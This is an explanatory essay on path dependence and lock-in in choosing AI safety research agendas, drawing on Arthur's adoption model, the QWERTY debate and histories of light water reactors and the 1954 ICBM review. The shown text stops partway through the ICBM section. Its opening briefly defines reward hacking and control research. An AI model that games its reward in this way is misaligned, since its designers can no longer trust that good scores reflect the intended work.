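# Path dependence and lock-in in the choice of AI safety research and funding

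## How an early choice becomes hard to reverse

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about the dangers of machines more capable than people. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned this concern into five technical problems: unwanted side effects, reward hacking (a system scores well without doing what its designers meant), oversight of work that is hard for people to check, safe exploration, and reliable behaviour in conditions unlike those in training. Several approaches grew out of that list. Alignment research tries to give a system the objectives its designers intend, control research limits the damage a system could do if its objectives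 were wrong, and interpretability research explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings.

Laboratories, donors, governments and researchers all help choose the field's research agendas, meaning the sets of problems and methods that groups of researchers pursue together. The balance among them has changed. In *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a 2026 dataset of 323 events in the field's history, researchers account for 56% of the recorded activity from 2005 to 2013, but 29% from 2024 to 2026, when companies account for 26% and government bodies for 24%. These shares are a rough guide because they depend on which events the compiler found. A poor choice that persists is harmful in this field because time is short. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if developers replace their models twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to learn from each one. A field that needs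 years to leave a weak agenda may miss the chance to learn from several generations of models.

In economics, path dependence means that the outcome of a process depends on the order of earlier events, not only on the merits of the options. Railway gauge, the distance between the rails, is an example. The English railway pioneer George Stephenson set his rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart because he had used that width on old coal tramways near Newcastle. The economic historian Douglas Puffert recounts that engineers have mostly favoured broader gauges, yet more than half of the world's railway routes use Stephenson's.

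An early choice becomes hard to reverse partly because of increasing returns, which means that each adoption of an option makes the next more attractive. A new railway gained more from Stephenson's gauge when more of its neighbours already used it, since trains could then run through. Changing gauge later carried a switching cost, which is whatever people must give up or rebuild to change options. Lock-in is the state in which people keep choosing one option because the switching cost is greater than what any one of them would gain by leaving. A railway that changed gauge alone would have cut itself off from its neighbours, even if all of them might have gained by changing together.

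### A model of two competing options

The economist W. Brian Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, showed how lock-in can arise among people who each choose sensibly. Two options, A and B, compete to replace an outdated one. Half the adopters, type R, naturally prefer A, and the other half, type S, naturally prefer B. They arrive one at a time in random order, and each must choose on arrival and keep that choice.

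Write $n_A$ and $n_B$ for the numbers who have already chosen each option. The payoffs are:

| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R adopter | $a_R + r\,n_A$ | $b_R + r\,n_B$ |
| S adopter | $a_S + s\,n_A$ | $b_S + s\,n_B$ |

The two natural preferences are $a_R > b_R$ and $b_S > a_S$. Here $r$ and $s$ are the amounts each past adoption adds to the payoff, and both are positive under increasing returns.

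An S adopter defects to A when $a_S + s\,n_A > b_S + s\,n_B$, which rearranges to

$$n_A - n_B > \frac{b_S - a_S}{s}.$$

The left side is A's lead in adoptions. The right side is how large that lead must be before A's popularity outweighs the S adopter's preference for B. By the same reasoning, an R adopter chooses B despite preferring A once B's lead exceeds $(a_R - b_R)/r$.

While the lead stays between these thresholds, every R takes A and every S takes B. The lead therefore follows a random walk, moving up or down by one with equal probability. Once A's lead passes the S adopters' threshold, both types take A. Each adoption then widens the lead and makes A more attractive to the next arrival, so nobody takes B again. A random walk between two such thresholds eventually passes one of them with probability one, after which every new adopter takes the same option.

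For example, suppose each past adoption adds 1 to an option's payoff. Before anyone has adopted either option, R adopters get 10 from A and 6.5 from B, and S adopters get 6.5 from A and 10 from B. Each type's preference is therefore worth 3.5 adoptions. When A leads by 3, its payoff to an S adopter rises from 6.5 to 9.5, relative to B's 10, so the S adopter still chooses B. When A leads by 4, its payoff rises to 10.5, and every later adopter of either type chooses A. If the first six arrivals are R, R, S, R, R, R, then A's lead runs 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 4, and no one chooses B after the sixth choice.

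Let $p(d)$ be the probability that A wins from a lead of $d$. The next choice is equally likely to raise or lower the lead by one, so $p(d)$ is the average of $p(d-1)$ and $p(d+1)$. This means that $p$ rises in a straight line from 0 at $d=-4$ to 1 at $d=4$, so $p(d) = (d+4)/8$. Similar reasoning shows that the contest takes an average of $16 - d^2$ more choices to settle.

| A's lead | Chance that A wins | Average number of choices until one option locks in |
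|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 16 |
| 1 | 62.5% | 15 |
| 2 | 75% | 12 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 7 |
| 4 | 100% | 0 |

From a tie, each option wins half the time, and the contest lasts 16 choices on average. A head start of 2 raises the leader's chance to 75%. If the preference gap were large enough that an option needed a lead of 8 to win, rather than 4, the average contest from a tie would last 64 choices, because the length grows with the square of the lead required. Strong attachments or weak returns to adoption keep a contest open for longer.

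Unequal attachments also favor one option over the other. Suppose A needs a lead of 4 to win over the S adopters, but B needs a lead of 6 to win over the more stubborn R adopters. A then wins 60% of contests that start from a tie, rather than the 50% it would win if the attachments were equal, regardless of what the two options would have delivered later.

This process requires increasing returns. If past adoptions made no difference, nobody would abandon their preferred option, and each option would end up with half the adopters. With diminishing returns, adopters would switch to whichever option was behind, shrinking the lead. In both cases the effects of arrival order even out. Under increasing returns they accumulate, so an observer who knew every preference and payoff, but not the order of arrival, still could not predict the winner. Every contest in the example starts from the same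 tie, so the winner depends on what happens along the way. This helps explain why the complexity scholar Scott Page, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, distinguishes path dependence from sensitivity to initial conditions.

By the same arithmetic, a funder has more influence early on. A donor who pays for two extra adoptions of A when the options are tied raises A's chance of winning from 50% to 75%. If B already leads by 10, the same two adoptions only cut the lead to 8, and everyone keeps choosing B. At a lead of 10, the donor would have to pay even an R adopter more than 6.5 to choose A, and the price rises with each further adoption of B. Arthur adds that a subsidy large enough to revive the excluded option may drive out the dominant one. He advises a government with a clear favourite to intervene on its behalf at the outset.

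In the symmetrical example, neither option is better for everyone. Arthur later changed the model so that adopters could lock in to a worse option. In the payoffs that Puffert reproduces from that version, all adopters have the same tastes. Option A is worth 10 to its first adopter and gains 1 for every ten adoptions. Option B is worth only 4 at first but gains 3 for every ten, so it would equal A after 30 adoptions and exceed it afterwards. The first adopter chooses A, and so does everyone after, because A keeps improving while B, which nobody has adopted, is still worth 4. If each payoff holds for ten adopters before it rises, a hundred people who all choose A get a total payoff of 1,450, whereas they would have got 1,750 if they had all chosen B. The group ends up with the worse option without any accident, because each person chooses the option that is better for them at the time.

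Arthur's model rests on strong assumptions, most of which he lists. It assumes that adopters cannot wait, that they do not try to guess what later adopters will do, and that nobody owns or promotes either option. It also assumes that returns keep growing, because both options can survive if the gains from experience run out at some level. When two options both continue to do well in a real contest, one of these conditions has probably failed.

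### Options that never get a second trial

Unlike the adopters in Arthur's model, researchers choosing a method often don't know how much each option would benefit them today. Liebowitz and Margolis's *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* describes a 1991 model by the economist Robin Cowan in which people choose between technologies of unknown merit. Each trial improves the technology through experience and reduces uncertainty about how good it is. The reduction in uncertainty can produce lock-in by itself, because people learn nothing more about an option they have stopped trying.

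Suppose method A is known to succeed 45% of the time. Method B succeeds 70% of the time, but it is new, and researchers start by treating every possible success rate for it as equally likely. Their average estimate is 50%, so they try B first. There is a 30% chance that this first trial fails, which would lower their estimate for B to about 33% and lead them to switch to A. Using A gives them no new information about B, so they never revise that estimate. One unlucky result is therefore enough to make them abandon the better method permanently, and a success followed by two failures would have the same effect.

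People who overrate a method keep using it and learn from the disappointing results, but people who underrate it stop using it and so get no results that could correct them. Liebowitz and Margolis note that in Cowan's model, a planner who valued each trial partly for what it teaches would try the abandoned method more often. This is one argument for funding several approaches at once. A single researcher with a grant to renew has less reason to run these extra trials, since colleagues get most of the benefit from what they teach.

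### What feeds on itself in research

Adoption can make a research agenda more attractive to the next researcher in several ways, even though people don't buy agendas as they would typewriters.

Skill is the most direct reason an early choice becomes hard to reverse. *The Bayesian Foundations of Learning by Doing* (1994) models someone who learns about a technology by using it and loses part of that expertise when switching to another. Gains from practice on any one technology are bounded in the model, so lasting growth requires repeated switching despite these losses. There is good evidence that scientists face something similar. Hill, Yin and colleagues measured how far researchers moved from their previous work across millions of papers and patents, and found that the impact of new work falls steeply with that distance, an effect they call the pivot penalty. Impact depends on readers as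 well as authors, so the penalty may reflect both newcomers' lack of practice and a poorer reception for their work, and both matter to a researcher deciding whether to move.

Money can overcome scientists' reluctance to change topics. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) used data from the US National Institutes of Health to study how scientists responded when the agency offered grants for particular topics. It took a substantial amount of funding to get a scientist to change topic even slightly. Myers also found that more productive scientists pursued these grants, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

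Tools can also make an early choice hard to reverse. The first group to use a method writes the software, collects the data and finds out what goes wrong, and the next group starts from there. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule used to compare AI systems, have a similar effect. A researcher who wants to compare a new result with twenty old ones has to use the same benchmark, much as a new railway has to match the track gauge of its neighbours to connect with them.

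Reputation and peer review can also make an early choice hard to reverse. People who succeed with a method go on to judge papers, advise donors and train students, and they are well placed to recognise good work of the kind they do themselves. It is hard to say how strong this effect is in AI safety. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on a 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who observed the community's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. They described close-knit networks, a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and a risk of intellectual monoculture. These observations show that the mechanism exists, but they don't measure how many good proposals fail because of it.

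AI itself may strengthen all of these. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (2026) argues that most scientific uses of AI speed up work inside an existing paradigm, the shared assumptions, methods and model problems that define good work in a field. Faster progress inside a paradigm makes it harder to leave. The argument is plausible for a method that has mature software and a clear score for an AI system to improve. The overall effect is less clear, because the same systems could also make it easier to switch by helping researchers learn an unfamiliar method or rebuild its tools.

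Research also has diminishing returns. Easy results run out, crowded topics make it harder to stand out, and journals reward novelty. These pressures push people toward neglected options, and if they are strong enough, an early choice can still be reversed. The skills, tools and shared measures built around that choice therefore establish lock-in only if they outweigh these pressures.

### Was the error avoidable?

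The main dispute about path dependence concerns blame. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that early choices have lasting effects, but they doubt that these effects often leave people worse off than they needed to be. They distinguish three degrees of path dependence:

- First-degree: an early choice persists, and no harm comes of it. Two options were equally good and one of them became standard.
- Second-degree: the choice turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known that at the time. People regret it without having made a mistake.
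- Third-degree: the choice is worse, someone knew or could have found out, and there was a feasible way to do better which nobody took.

Only third-degree path dependence involves a remediable error, a poor outcome that a feasible action, known at the time, would have avoided. If consulting all the adopters and moving them together would have cost more than they stood to gain, then on this view no better outcome was feasible, and economists who call the result inefficient are comparing it with one that could not have been achieved.

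Liebowitz and Margolis argue that remediable errors should be rare because they require an odd distribution of knowledge. In the example where B's payoff overtakes A's after 30 adoptions, if everybody knows the payoffs, they can see that B will be better for a large group and settle on it. If nobody knows the payoffs, the loss is regrettable but not remediable. A remediable error requires someone who knows that B is better but fails to profit from that knowledge, and adopters who see only their own next payoff.

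They also find a gap in this account. If later adopters always do better than earlier ones, no one should want to go first, and neither option would get started unless something rewarded the first adopters. Usually an owner provides that reward. A landowner offers cheap leases to the first firms in a new district and recovers the money in rent once the district fills up, and a patent holder can sell below cost at first for the same reason. But an owner who can solve the starting problem can also solve the problem of choosing between A and B, because the owner of the better option has a larger future surplus to draw on and can afford to outbid the owner of the worse one.

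This argument is strong for video recorders, which Liebowitz and Margolis examine at length, but weaker for research. A method published in a paper usually has no owner who could pay its first users and charge later ones. A large donor or government agency can pay the first users and bring people together to agree on a change of course, but it collects no rent if the method succeeds, so it lacks the landowner's incentive to find out which method is better. Still, it is fair to ask anyone who claims that a field took a wrong turn to name who could have acted and what they could have done.

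The economic historian Paul David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, thought the critics had assumed what they set out to prove. They reason that if a much better option existed, someone would have made money by switching to it, so since nobody has switched, no such option can exist. David says this amounts to claiming that market failure cannot happen because markets would correct it. He also thought the burden of proof should fall on those who believe a competitive market found the best option, because standard theory gives no reason to expect that result when there are increasing returns.

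David's other objection was that efficiency is the wrong test of whether path dependence matters. Several outcomes can be equally efficient and still differ greatly in who gains from them, and history is then needed to explain which one came about. He proposed that historians take on the more modest task of finding the branch points. At each one, they would show that more than one path was feasible and that people who took one would not soon have drifted back to another. They would also show that the choice among the paths was an unintended result of many separate decisions, or that a dominant actor made it for reasons that gave little weight to the later consequences. This is what he meant by "historical accident", though the decision may have been an entirely rational way to pursue some other goal.

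He also pointed out that people stuck with a poor standard will patch it, and after enough patching it may work nearly as well as the alternative. Comparing the two today would then suggest that little was lost, because the comparison leaves out the work that went into the patches.

Part of the disagreement is about words. David and Arthur use "lock-in" for a stable state that nobody can profitably leave on their own, so a case can qualify without being a remediable error. Puffert observes that the cases cited by David and Arthur's side typically involve poor foresight, which makes them second-degree by the critics' own definitions. On the substance, David is right that survival is poor evidence of merit once adoption encourages further adoption. But showing that the survivor is inferior requires evidence about the alternative, and the dispute over the typewriter shows how hard such evidence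 is to get.

Christopher Sholes settled on the QWERTY keyboard layout in 1873 because it made the typebars of his machine jam less often. Later machines did not have this problem. In David's account, as Puffert summarises it, QWERTY pulled ahead because typing schools and manuals happened to teach eight-finger touch typing on it first. Offices then bought QWERTY machines because trained typists could use them, which gave new typists a reason to learn the same layout. On this account, the layout August Dvorak introduced in the 1930s was better but came too late to displace QWERTY.

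Liebowitz and Margolis attacked the claim that Dvorak's layout was much better than QWERTY. They showed that the experiments behind it were dubious, and cited ergonomic studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2% to 6% at most. The experiments they trusted suggested that retraining typists would never recover its cost. Deirdre McCloskey, another sceptic, asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists had not found it profitable to change keyboards. David dismissed her question as circular, but it seems to deserve more weight. A company of that size could keep much of the benefit of faster typing, so its inaction is some evidence that the benefit is small. It is little help, though, in explaining how QWERTY won. On that, Puffert finds that the critics never answered the point about typing schools. They argued that manufacturers could have offered training on rival keyboards, but did not show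 that any did. QWERTY is thus a reasonable candidate for path dependence but a poor one for remediable error. David himself considered it a minor illustration and pointed to others, including the light-water nuclear reactor.

### Four questions for any case

The theory and the dispute over it suggest four questions to ask wherever an early choice seems to have stuck.

1. Did the early lead come from something other than merit? Stephenson's old tramway is the model here: a reason that made sense at the time and had little to do with how well the option would serve later users. If the option led because it was better, and it stayed better, its persistence needs no special explanation.

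2. Did adoption feed on itself? There should be an identifiable channel, such as trained people, shared tools or a common measure, through which each adoption made the next more likely. An option can also persist because a single powerful backer keeps paying for it, and in that case it may collapse as soon as the backer changes its mind.

3. Was a better option known, and when? The date separates regret from error. Evidence that appeared ten years after the choice can't convict the people who made it, though it can count against those who stayed with the choice afterwards. Where nobody gave the alternative a proper trial, as in Cowan's model, the honest answer may be that its merit is still unknown.

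4. Was there a feasible way to switch? Someone must have had the authority or the money to move enough people at once, at a cost below the gain. If nobody did, the field may well have been locked in, but the remedy would have had to begin with creating someone who could act.

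## The Navy's reactor and civilian nuclear power

Most nuclear power stations use light water reactors, a type the US Navy developed to drive submarines. The IAEA's *Nuclear Power Reactors in the World* (2025), an annual survey by the United Nations' nuclear agency, lists 417 reactors in operation at the end of 2024. Of these, 351 were light water reactors, which made up 90% of the world's nuclear generating capacity.

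Robin Cowan, whose model of untried technologies was described earlier, also wrote the best-known study of this case. *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) argues that the Navy's work gave light-water reactors a head start over designs that may have suited power stations better. Unlike Dvorak's keyboard, some of those designs were used on a large scale in Canada, Britain and France, so there is evidence of how well they work.

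### How the reactors differ

A nuclear reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms. Each split releases neutrons, which can split more atoms and keep the reaction going. Uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium, is the only natural form that can sustain this reaction. It splits much more readily when the neutrons move slowly, so most reactors contain a moderator to slow them. They also contain a coolant, which carries away the heat to make steam.

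In a light water reactor, ordinary water both cools the core and slows the neutrons. It also absorbs some neutrons, so the fuel has to be enriched uranium, which contains a larger share of uranium-235 than natural uranium does. A pressurised water reactor keeps the water under enough pressure to stay liquid and uses it to boil a separate supply. A boiling water reactor makes steam in the reactor itself.

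Canada chose heavy water reactors. Heavy water contains deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen, and absorbs very few neutrons, so these reactors can run on natural uranium, but heavy water is expensive to make. Britain and France began with gas graphite reactors, in which blocks of graphite slow the neutrons and a gas such as carbon dioxide removes the heat. These can also run on natural uranium, though they are bulky. The United States already had enrichment plants from its weapons programme, so light water reactors' need for enriched fuel was less of a drawback there than elsewhere.

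### From submarine engine to power station

In 1946 the Navy sent Captain Hyman Rickover, four other officers and three civilians to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to learn about reactors. *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy*, an officially sponsored account by the historian Francis Duncan (1990), points out that Rickover had no mandate to build a reactor and no organisation or laboratory of his own. Within a few years he had all three and had narrowed the options to two: a pressurised water reactor, which Westinghouse developed at the Bettis laboratory, and a reactor cooled by liquid sodium, which General Electric developed at the Knolls laboratory.

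The nuclear engineer Nick Touran (2020) writes in *Nuclear Reactor Development History* that Rickover at first preferred sodium, which promised silent pumps and high efficiency. Alvin Weinberg's team at Oak Ridge made the case for water. Neutrons travel only a fifth as far in water as in graphite, so a water reactor could be small enough for a submarine, and naval engineers already knew how to handle water.

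The Navy then tested both designs. The water prototype, in the Idaho desert, simulated an Atlantic crossing in June 1953. The sodium prototype leaked, and so did the same system in the submarine *Seawolf*, which the Navy eventually refitted with a pressurised water reactor. These results supported using light water in submarines, but nobody had yet compared it with its rivals as a source of cheap electricity.

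Cowan traces the rush toward civilian power to 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. At first, the test held civilian reactors back because weapons took nearly all the uranium. General Electric had meant the sodium project at Knolls to become the first economic power reactor, but in April 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of US nuclear technology, turned it over to submarine work. The design had proved harder than expected, but the worsening military situation also contributed to the change, so one of light water's rivals lost its civilian backing partly because of the Navy's needs.

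Light water reactors got their chance at civilian use in 1953, after the new Eisenhower administration cancelled a reactor for an aircraft carrier as a budget cut. The administration offered to reconsider if the commission redirected the project to civilian power. Eisenhower wanted the United States to build the world's first large nuclear power station, and Rickover had just shown that the pressurised water design worked.

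Many of the commission's reactor staff objected. They argued that pressurised-water reactors wasted uranium-235 and that a plant derived from the carrier reactor would be too small to matter economically. They also feared that Rickover would dominate the civilian programme. Decades before Arthur published his model of how technologies become locked in, they warned that sponsoring the plant for prestige could distort the development of nuclear technology. The commissioners were split, but they gave Rickover the project on 16 June and reaffirmed the decision on 9 July after a last attempt to overturn it.

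The plant, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, reached its full output of 60 megawatts in December 1957. Touran estimates that it cost about ten times as much to build as an equivalent fossil-fuel plant. Later builders could draw on much of the work done for it. Many of its pumps, valves and steam generators were the first for a civilian reactor. Tests in 1954 showed that the planned uranium alloy fuel would corrode, so Rickover's engineers had to find another. In April 1955 he chose uranium dioxide pellets in zirconium alloy tubes, which the civilian industry then adopted widely. The Navy's engineers published technical manuals, and in 1959 the commission opened a school for reactor operators at the plant.

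### Orders before evidence

Cowan reports that in 1955 engineers believed about 100 types of reactor were feasible, and that by 1958 only about 12 were under serious consideration. The commission funded several types under its five-year plan of 1954, which covered pressurised water, boiling water, a sodium-cooled graphite reactor, a reactor with its fuel dissolved in liquid, and a breeder, which makes more fuel than it consumes. But by the end of 1961, according to Duncan, 11 of the 16 civilian prototypes that had followed Shippingport were light water reactors, counting those running, under construction or planned.

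One of these was the Yankee plant at Rowe, Massachusetts, which a group of ten utilities finished for 23% less than they had expected. Most utilities still held back. A commission study in 1961 attributed this to the financial risk of construction, the shortage of data from working plants and the difficulty of finding sites.

From 1963, General Electric and Westinghouse removed much of the financial risk by offering complete plants at a fixed price, and they lost heavily on the 14 they sold this way. Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues (2016) found in *Innovation Pathway Study*, a history for the US Department of Energy, that these low prices led other utilities to underestimate what a reactor would cost, and many went on to order plants without a price guarantee. Utilities still had no operating data from full-scale commercial plants, because the first ones did not start up until 1968 and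 1969. By then, they had ordered another 70 gigawatts of light water capacity, more than a thousand times the output of Shippingport.

Liebowitz and Margolis argued that owners who subsidise early adopters should steer a market toward the better option, because its owner can afford to pay more. The fixed-price plants were such a subsidy. But both companies had learned reactor engineering on government contracts, and both were selling light-water reactors. The argument also depends on owners knowing roughly how good their product will become, and in 1963 neither company knew even what its own plants would cost.

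Light water then spread to countries that had begun with other reactor designs. France abandoned gas graphite for light water in 1969 and closed its last gas graphite reactor in 1994. All 57 of its operating reactors now use pressurised water. Britain moved away from gas-cooled reactors later. The *World Nuclear Performance Report 2025*, from the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, lists eight gas-cooled reactors there and one that uses pressurised water, but both reactors under construction in Britain use pressurised water.

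### Was light water the worse choice?

Cowan's main evidence against light water is its load factor, the electricity a reactor produces as a share of what it would produce at full power all year. Up to 1987, light water and gas graphite reactors averaged about 63%, and heavy water reactors about 73%. One reason is that operators can refuel a typical heavy water reactor while it is running but have to shut down a light water reactor.

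For the same capacity, a load factor of 73% yields 16% more electricity than one of 63%. A heavy water plant could therefore cost up to 16% more to build than a light water plant without having a higher construction cost per unit of electricity. Cowan also cites Canadian cost comparisons that favour heavy water. These deserve some caution, since Canada had a national industry built on the design. Which design is cheaper also depends on the interest rate, because heavy water plants tend to cost more to build and less to fuel.

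Cowan himself says nobody can show conclusively that light water is inferior. His load factors don't control for national regulation, and most of the heavy water reactors in his data were Canadian, so the figures partly compare Canada with everywhere else. Recent data suggest that the country matters a lot. According to the IAEA, in 2024 American reactors produced about 92% of their maximum output and French reactors about two thirds, though every reactor in both countries uses light water. That gap is more than twice the one Cowan found between heavy and light water. French operators often turn reactors down when demand is low, because nuclear power supplies 67% of the country's electricity.

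The ranking has also changed since he wrote. The later figures here come from the same annual series that Cowan used:

| Reactor type | Average load factor to 1987 | Average load factor, 2022–2024 | Reactors operating at end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light water, pressurised | about 63% for all light water | 81.0% | 308 |
| Light water, boiling | about 63% for all light water | 91.4% | 43 |
| Heavy water | about 73% | 74.1% | 45 |
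| Gas graphite | about 63% | 71.3% | 8 |

The recent load factor of heavy water reactors understates their reliability. These reactors need a long rebuild partway through their lives, and the agency counts them as operational during the work. Heavy water reactors lost 21.5% of their possible output to planned shutdowns, against 12.3% for pressurised water. If they had lost only 12.3%, their load factor would have been about 83%, slightly above pressurised water but still well below boiling water. The rebuilds are a drawback of the design, though, so it would be wrong to leave them out altogether.

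Light water's improvement doesn't show that it was the right choice in the 1950s. Reactors have run at higher load factors in each decade since the 1970s, and the World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026) puts the largest gains in the 1980s and 1990s, when most of the world's operators were running light water plants and learning how to run them better. David's point about patching applies here, because a comparison made today includes the benefit of decades of work on the design that won. Heavy water might have improved as much with as many engineers working on it, or it might already have been close to its limit.

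Gillespie and colleagues offer the best argument that light water deserved to win. They conclude that alternatives failed in the United States mainly because light water proved the most economical and reliable design in the commission's experiments and demonstration plants. The alternatives were tried too, and *Program on Technology Innovation* (2016), from the US utilities' research institute, EPRI, covers American work on sodium-cooled, high-temperature gas, molten salt and heavy water reactors. Some of the results were poor. Technical problems closed a sodium-cooled plant at Hallam, Nebraska, in 1964 and a plant using an organic liquid at Piqua, Ohio, in 1966.

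But light water entered these trials after years of naval work on its pumps, valves, fuel and materials. A utility could use the trials to decide which reactor to buy that year, but they were less useful to a government deciding which reactor to develop, because a design that starts behind may improve faster, as option B did in Arthur's example. Nobody tested the rivals after a similar amount of development, which would have been necessary to settle the matter.

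Alternatives have continued to lose ground. Of the 62 reactors under construction at the end of 2024, 56 were light water, two were heavy water and four were fast breeders. The World Nuclear Association reports that pressurised water reactors are growing in number, while boiling water and heavy water reactors have declined in recent years. A heavy water reactor that India connected to the grid in 2025 had taken 163 months to build, against 62 for a pressurised water reactor in China, but China builds a standard design in series, so the comparison is weak evidence about heavy water itself.

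The World Nuclear Association's *Reactor Database* lists 2026 construction dates, some possibly planned rather than actual, for a gas-cooled reactor in China and a heavy water reactor in India. It also includes a small boiling water reactor at Darlington in Canada. Canada chose light water for this project even though it has more experience with heavy water than any other country. That is evidence against heavy water being clearly better, but the choice may also reflect the advantages of joining a much larger world market.

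### A first customer with different needs

The Navy wanted an engine that would fit inside a hull, work reliably in combat and run for years without refuelling, and was willing to pay for it. Utilities had plenty of room and could stop to refuel, but they had to compete with coal on price. Light-water reactors had met the Navy's requirements better than the alternatives, but utilities could learn little from that about how well the reactors would meet their own.

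Utilities could correct some of the mismatch between the naval design and their own needs. Shippingport's core combined a "seed" of highly enriched uranium with a "blanket" of natural uranium, which was meant to last through at least two seeds. This suited Rickover, whose ultimate goal was a core that would last the life of a ship. The civilian industry rejected this design and chose a single kind of slightly enriched fuel, which was cheaper to make but needed replacing more often. Duncan concludes that the naval goal made no economic sense for power stations once uranium was no longer scarce.

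The industry could change the core without changing the rest of the plant, but replacing water with another moderator and coolant would have meant redesigning most of the reactor, including the fuel, the pressure vessel and the pumps. The Navy's influence therefore lasted longest in the choice of water, on which most other parts of the design depended.

The Navy's safety practices were much easier to abandon than its reactor design. At Shippingport, Rickover insisted on a government representative in the control room with the authority to shut the reactor down, and he delayed the plant's start until the utility agreed. John McCone, the commission's chairman, toured the naval facilities in 1958 and was impressed, but he worried that Rickover's methods were so elaborate and expensive that civilian companies were unlikely to adopt them. If he was right, civilian buyers were adopting the Navy's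 type of reactor without much of the discipline that had made it safe at sea.

A similar mismatch is possible in AI safety. Companies selling general-purpose assistants became the largest users of training from human feedback, which adjusts a model toward outputs that people rate more highly.

### Could anyone have chosen better?

The first of the four questions is whether the early lead came from something other than merit. Light water reactors led because they suited submarines, which was largely separate from their merit for power stations. Some of their advantages did carry over to power stations, including tested components and engineers who knew how to use them.

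It is harder to tell how much each adoption encouraged the next. The shared fuel, trained operators and experienced manufacturers are clear ways this could happen, and they outlasted any single backer. US orders stopped after 1975, but other countries kept building light water reactors. Yet Gillespie and colleagues found that construction costs and building times rose throughout the period as more American plants were built. They list tighter safety rules, larger and more complex designs, and inexperienced buyers among the likely causes. About half of the utilities that bought reactors bought only one, so they could not apply what they had learned to a second. Increasing returns are therefore much easier to find in reactor operation than in construction costs. A rival design would probably have faced the same rising costs, as well as its own development costs.

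The commission's staff knew of serious objections to light water in 1953, but these did not show that another design was better. Their main technical complaint, that the design wasted uranium-235, mattered less than they feared. Prospectors had begun to find large supplies of uranium in the American West by the end of 1951, and by the 1960s the industry no longer faced a shortage. American utilities ordered light water plants in the 1960s, before heavy water had established its good operating record. Canada's first commercial heavy water station, at Pickering, did not begin producing power until 1971. In Liebowitz and Margolis's terms, the choice of light water was at worst a second-degree case, a regrettable outcome that nobody could have foreseen.

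The commission could have changed course in 1953, when it controlled the fuel and most of the research money and its members were divided. It could have declined to build Shippingport or built a rival reactor alongside it. After the orders of the 1960s, no American body could have moved the manufacturers and dozens of utilities to another design at a reasonable cost. France managed to switch in 1969 because a state-owned utility ran its power stations, and even then it was switching to the design most others already used.

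Ordering so many plants before any full-scale one had run is a better candidate for a remediable error. Utilities knew that they lacked operating data, and so did the commission, which licensed every reactor. But demand for electricity was growing fast, and each utility would have preferred to let others find out what a reactor really cost. Utilities that waited until the early 1970s could have compared the first results from American light water plants with the first from Pickering, but they would have had to build coal-fired stations in the meantime.

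## The Air Force's bombers and the 1954 missile review

The leaders of the US Air Force had the authority to redirect their whole service, whereas nobody could move all American utilities to another reactor design once they had ordered light water reactors. Air Force leaders had built the service around crewed bombers, and in the early 1950s they spent little on long-range ballistic missiles. In February 1954, a committee of outside experts under the mathematician John von Neumann reconsidered how heavy the warhead of one such missile, Atlas, had to be and how accurately it had to land. In May, the Air Force's leaders made Atlas their top development priority.

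Historians disagree about why the Air Force waited until 1954 to give priority to an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). In *Developing the ICBM* (1976), Edmund Beard blames officers' attachment to bombers. In a University of Alberta doctoral thesis, *The United States Air Force and the Emergence of the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile*, Gainor (2011) argues that the early atomic bombs were too weak and too heavy for such a missile, and that the engineering was too hard.

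### Missiles that resembled aircraft

In the late 1940s only bombers could carry an atomic bomb to the Soviet Union. Strategic Air Command, which flew them, grew from about 52,000 people to more than 224,000 under General Curtis LeMay, who led it from 1948 to 1957. This growth reinforced itself because bomber officers held most of the Air Force's top jobs and helped choose who would join them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *White vs. LeMay* (2013) recounts that General Thomas White, as chief of staff, once returned a list of proposed brigadier generals to LeMay because it contained too many bomber pilots.

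The Air Force did work on long-range missiles, but it preferred the ones that flew like aircraft. Northrop's Snark had wings and a jet engine. North American Aviation's Navaho, also winged, took off with a rocket and flew the rest of the way on jet engines. Convair's Atlas was the only ballistic missile of the three. The Air Force had cancelled an earlier version in 1947 to save money, but Convair kept a small team going, partly at its own expense, and got a new contract in January 1951. From 1951 to 1954, Snark received $226 million and Navaho $248 million, together about 18 times the $26.2 million that Atlas received (Bair 2003, *An Examination of Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Development Within the United States*).

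Air Force policy at the time treated missiles as a type of aircraft, and officers gave Atlas a bomber's designation, XB-65. Neufeld (1990), an official Air Force historian, describes a protest from Lieutenant General Earle Partridge, who ran the service's research and development command. Partridge thought a weapon that could carry a hydrogen bomb more than 5,000 miles was undeniably revolutionary. He predicted a split between a small group of missile enthusiasts and the "old fogies" who would insist on aircraft. White, then in charge of operations, told Partridge that he had torn up his own reply because Partridge's points were good, but he did not change the policy.

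### What the missile had to do

Convair's 1951 contract called for a missile that could carry an 8,000-pound warhead 5,000 nautical miles and land within 1,500 feet of the target half the time. This allowed an error of about one part in 20,000 of the distance flown. With 1940s accuracy, a missile might have landed 75 miles from its target, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Air Force Got the ICBM* (2005).

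Early atomic bombs weighed about five tons and were effective only within about half a mile, so a missile carrying one had to be both enormous and very accurate. Convair's engineers thought a missile 160 feet tall with five to seven engines could do it.

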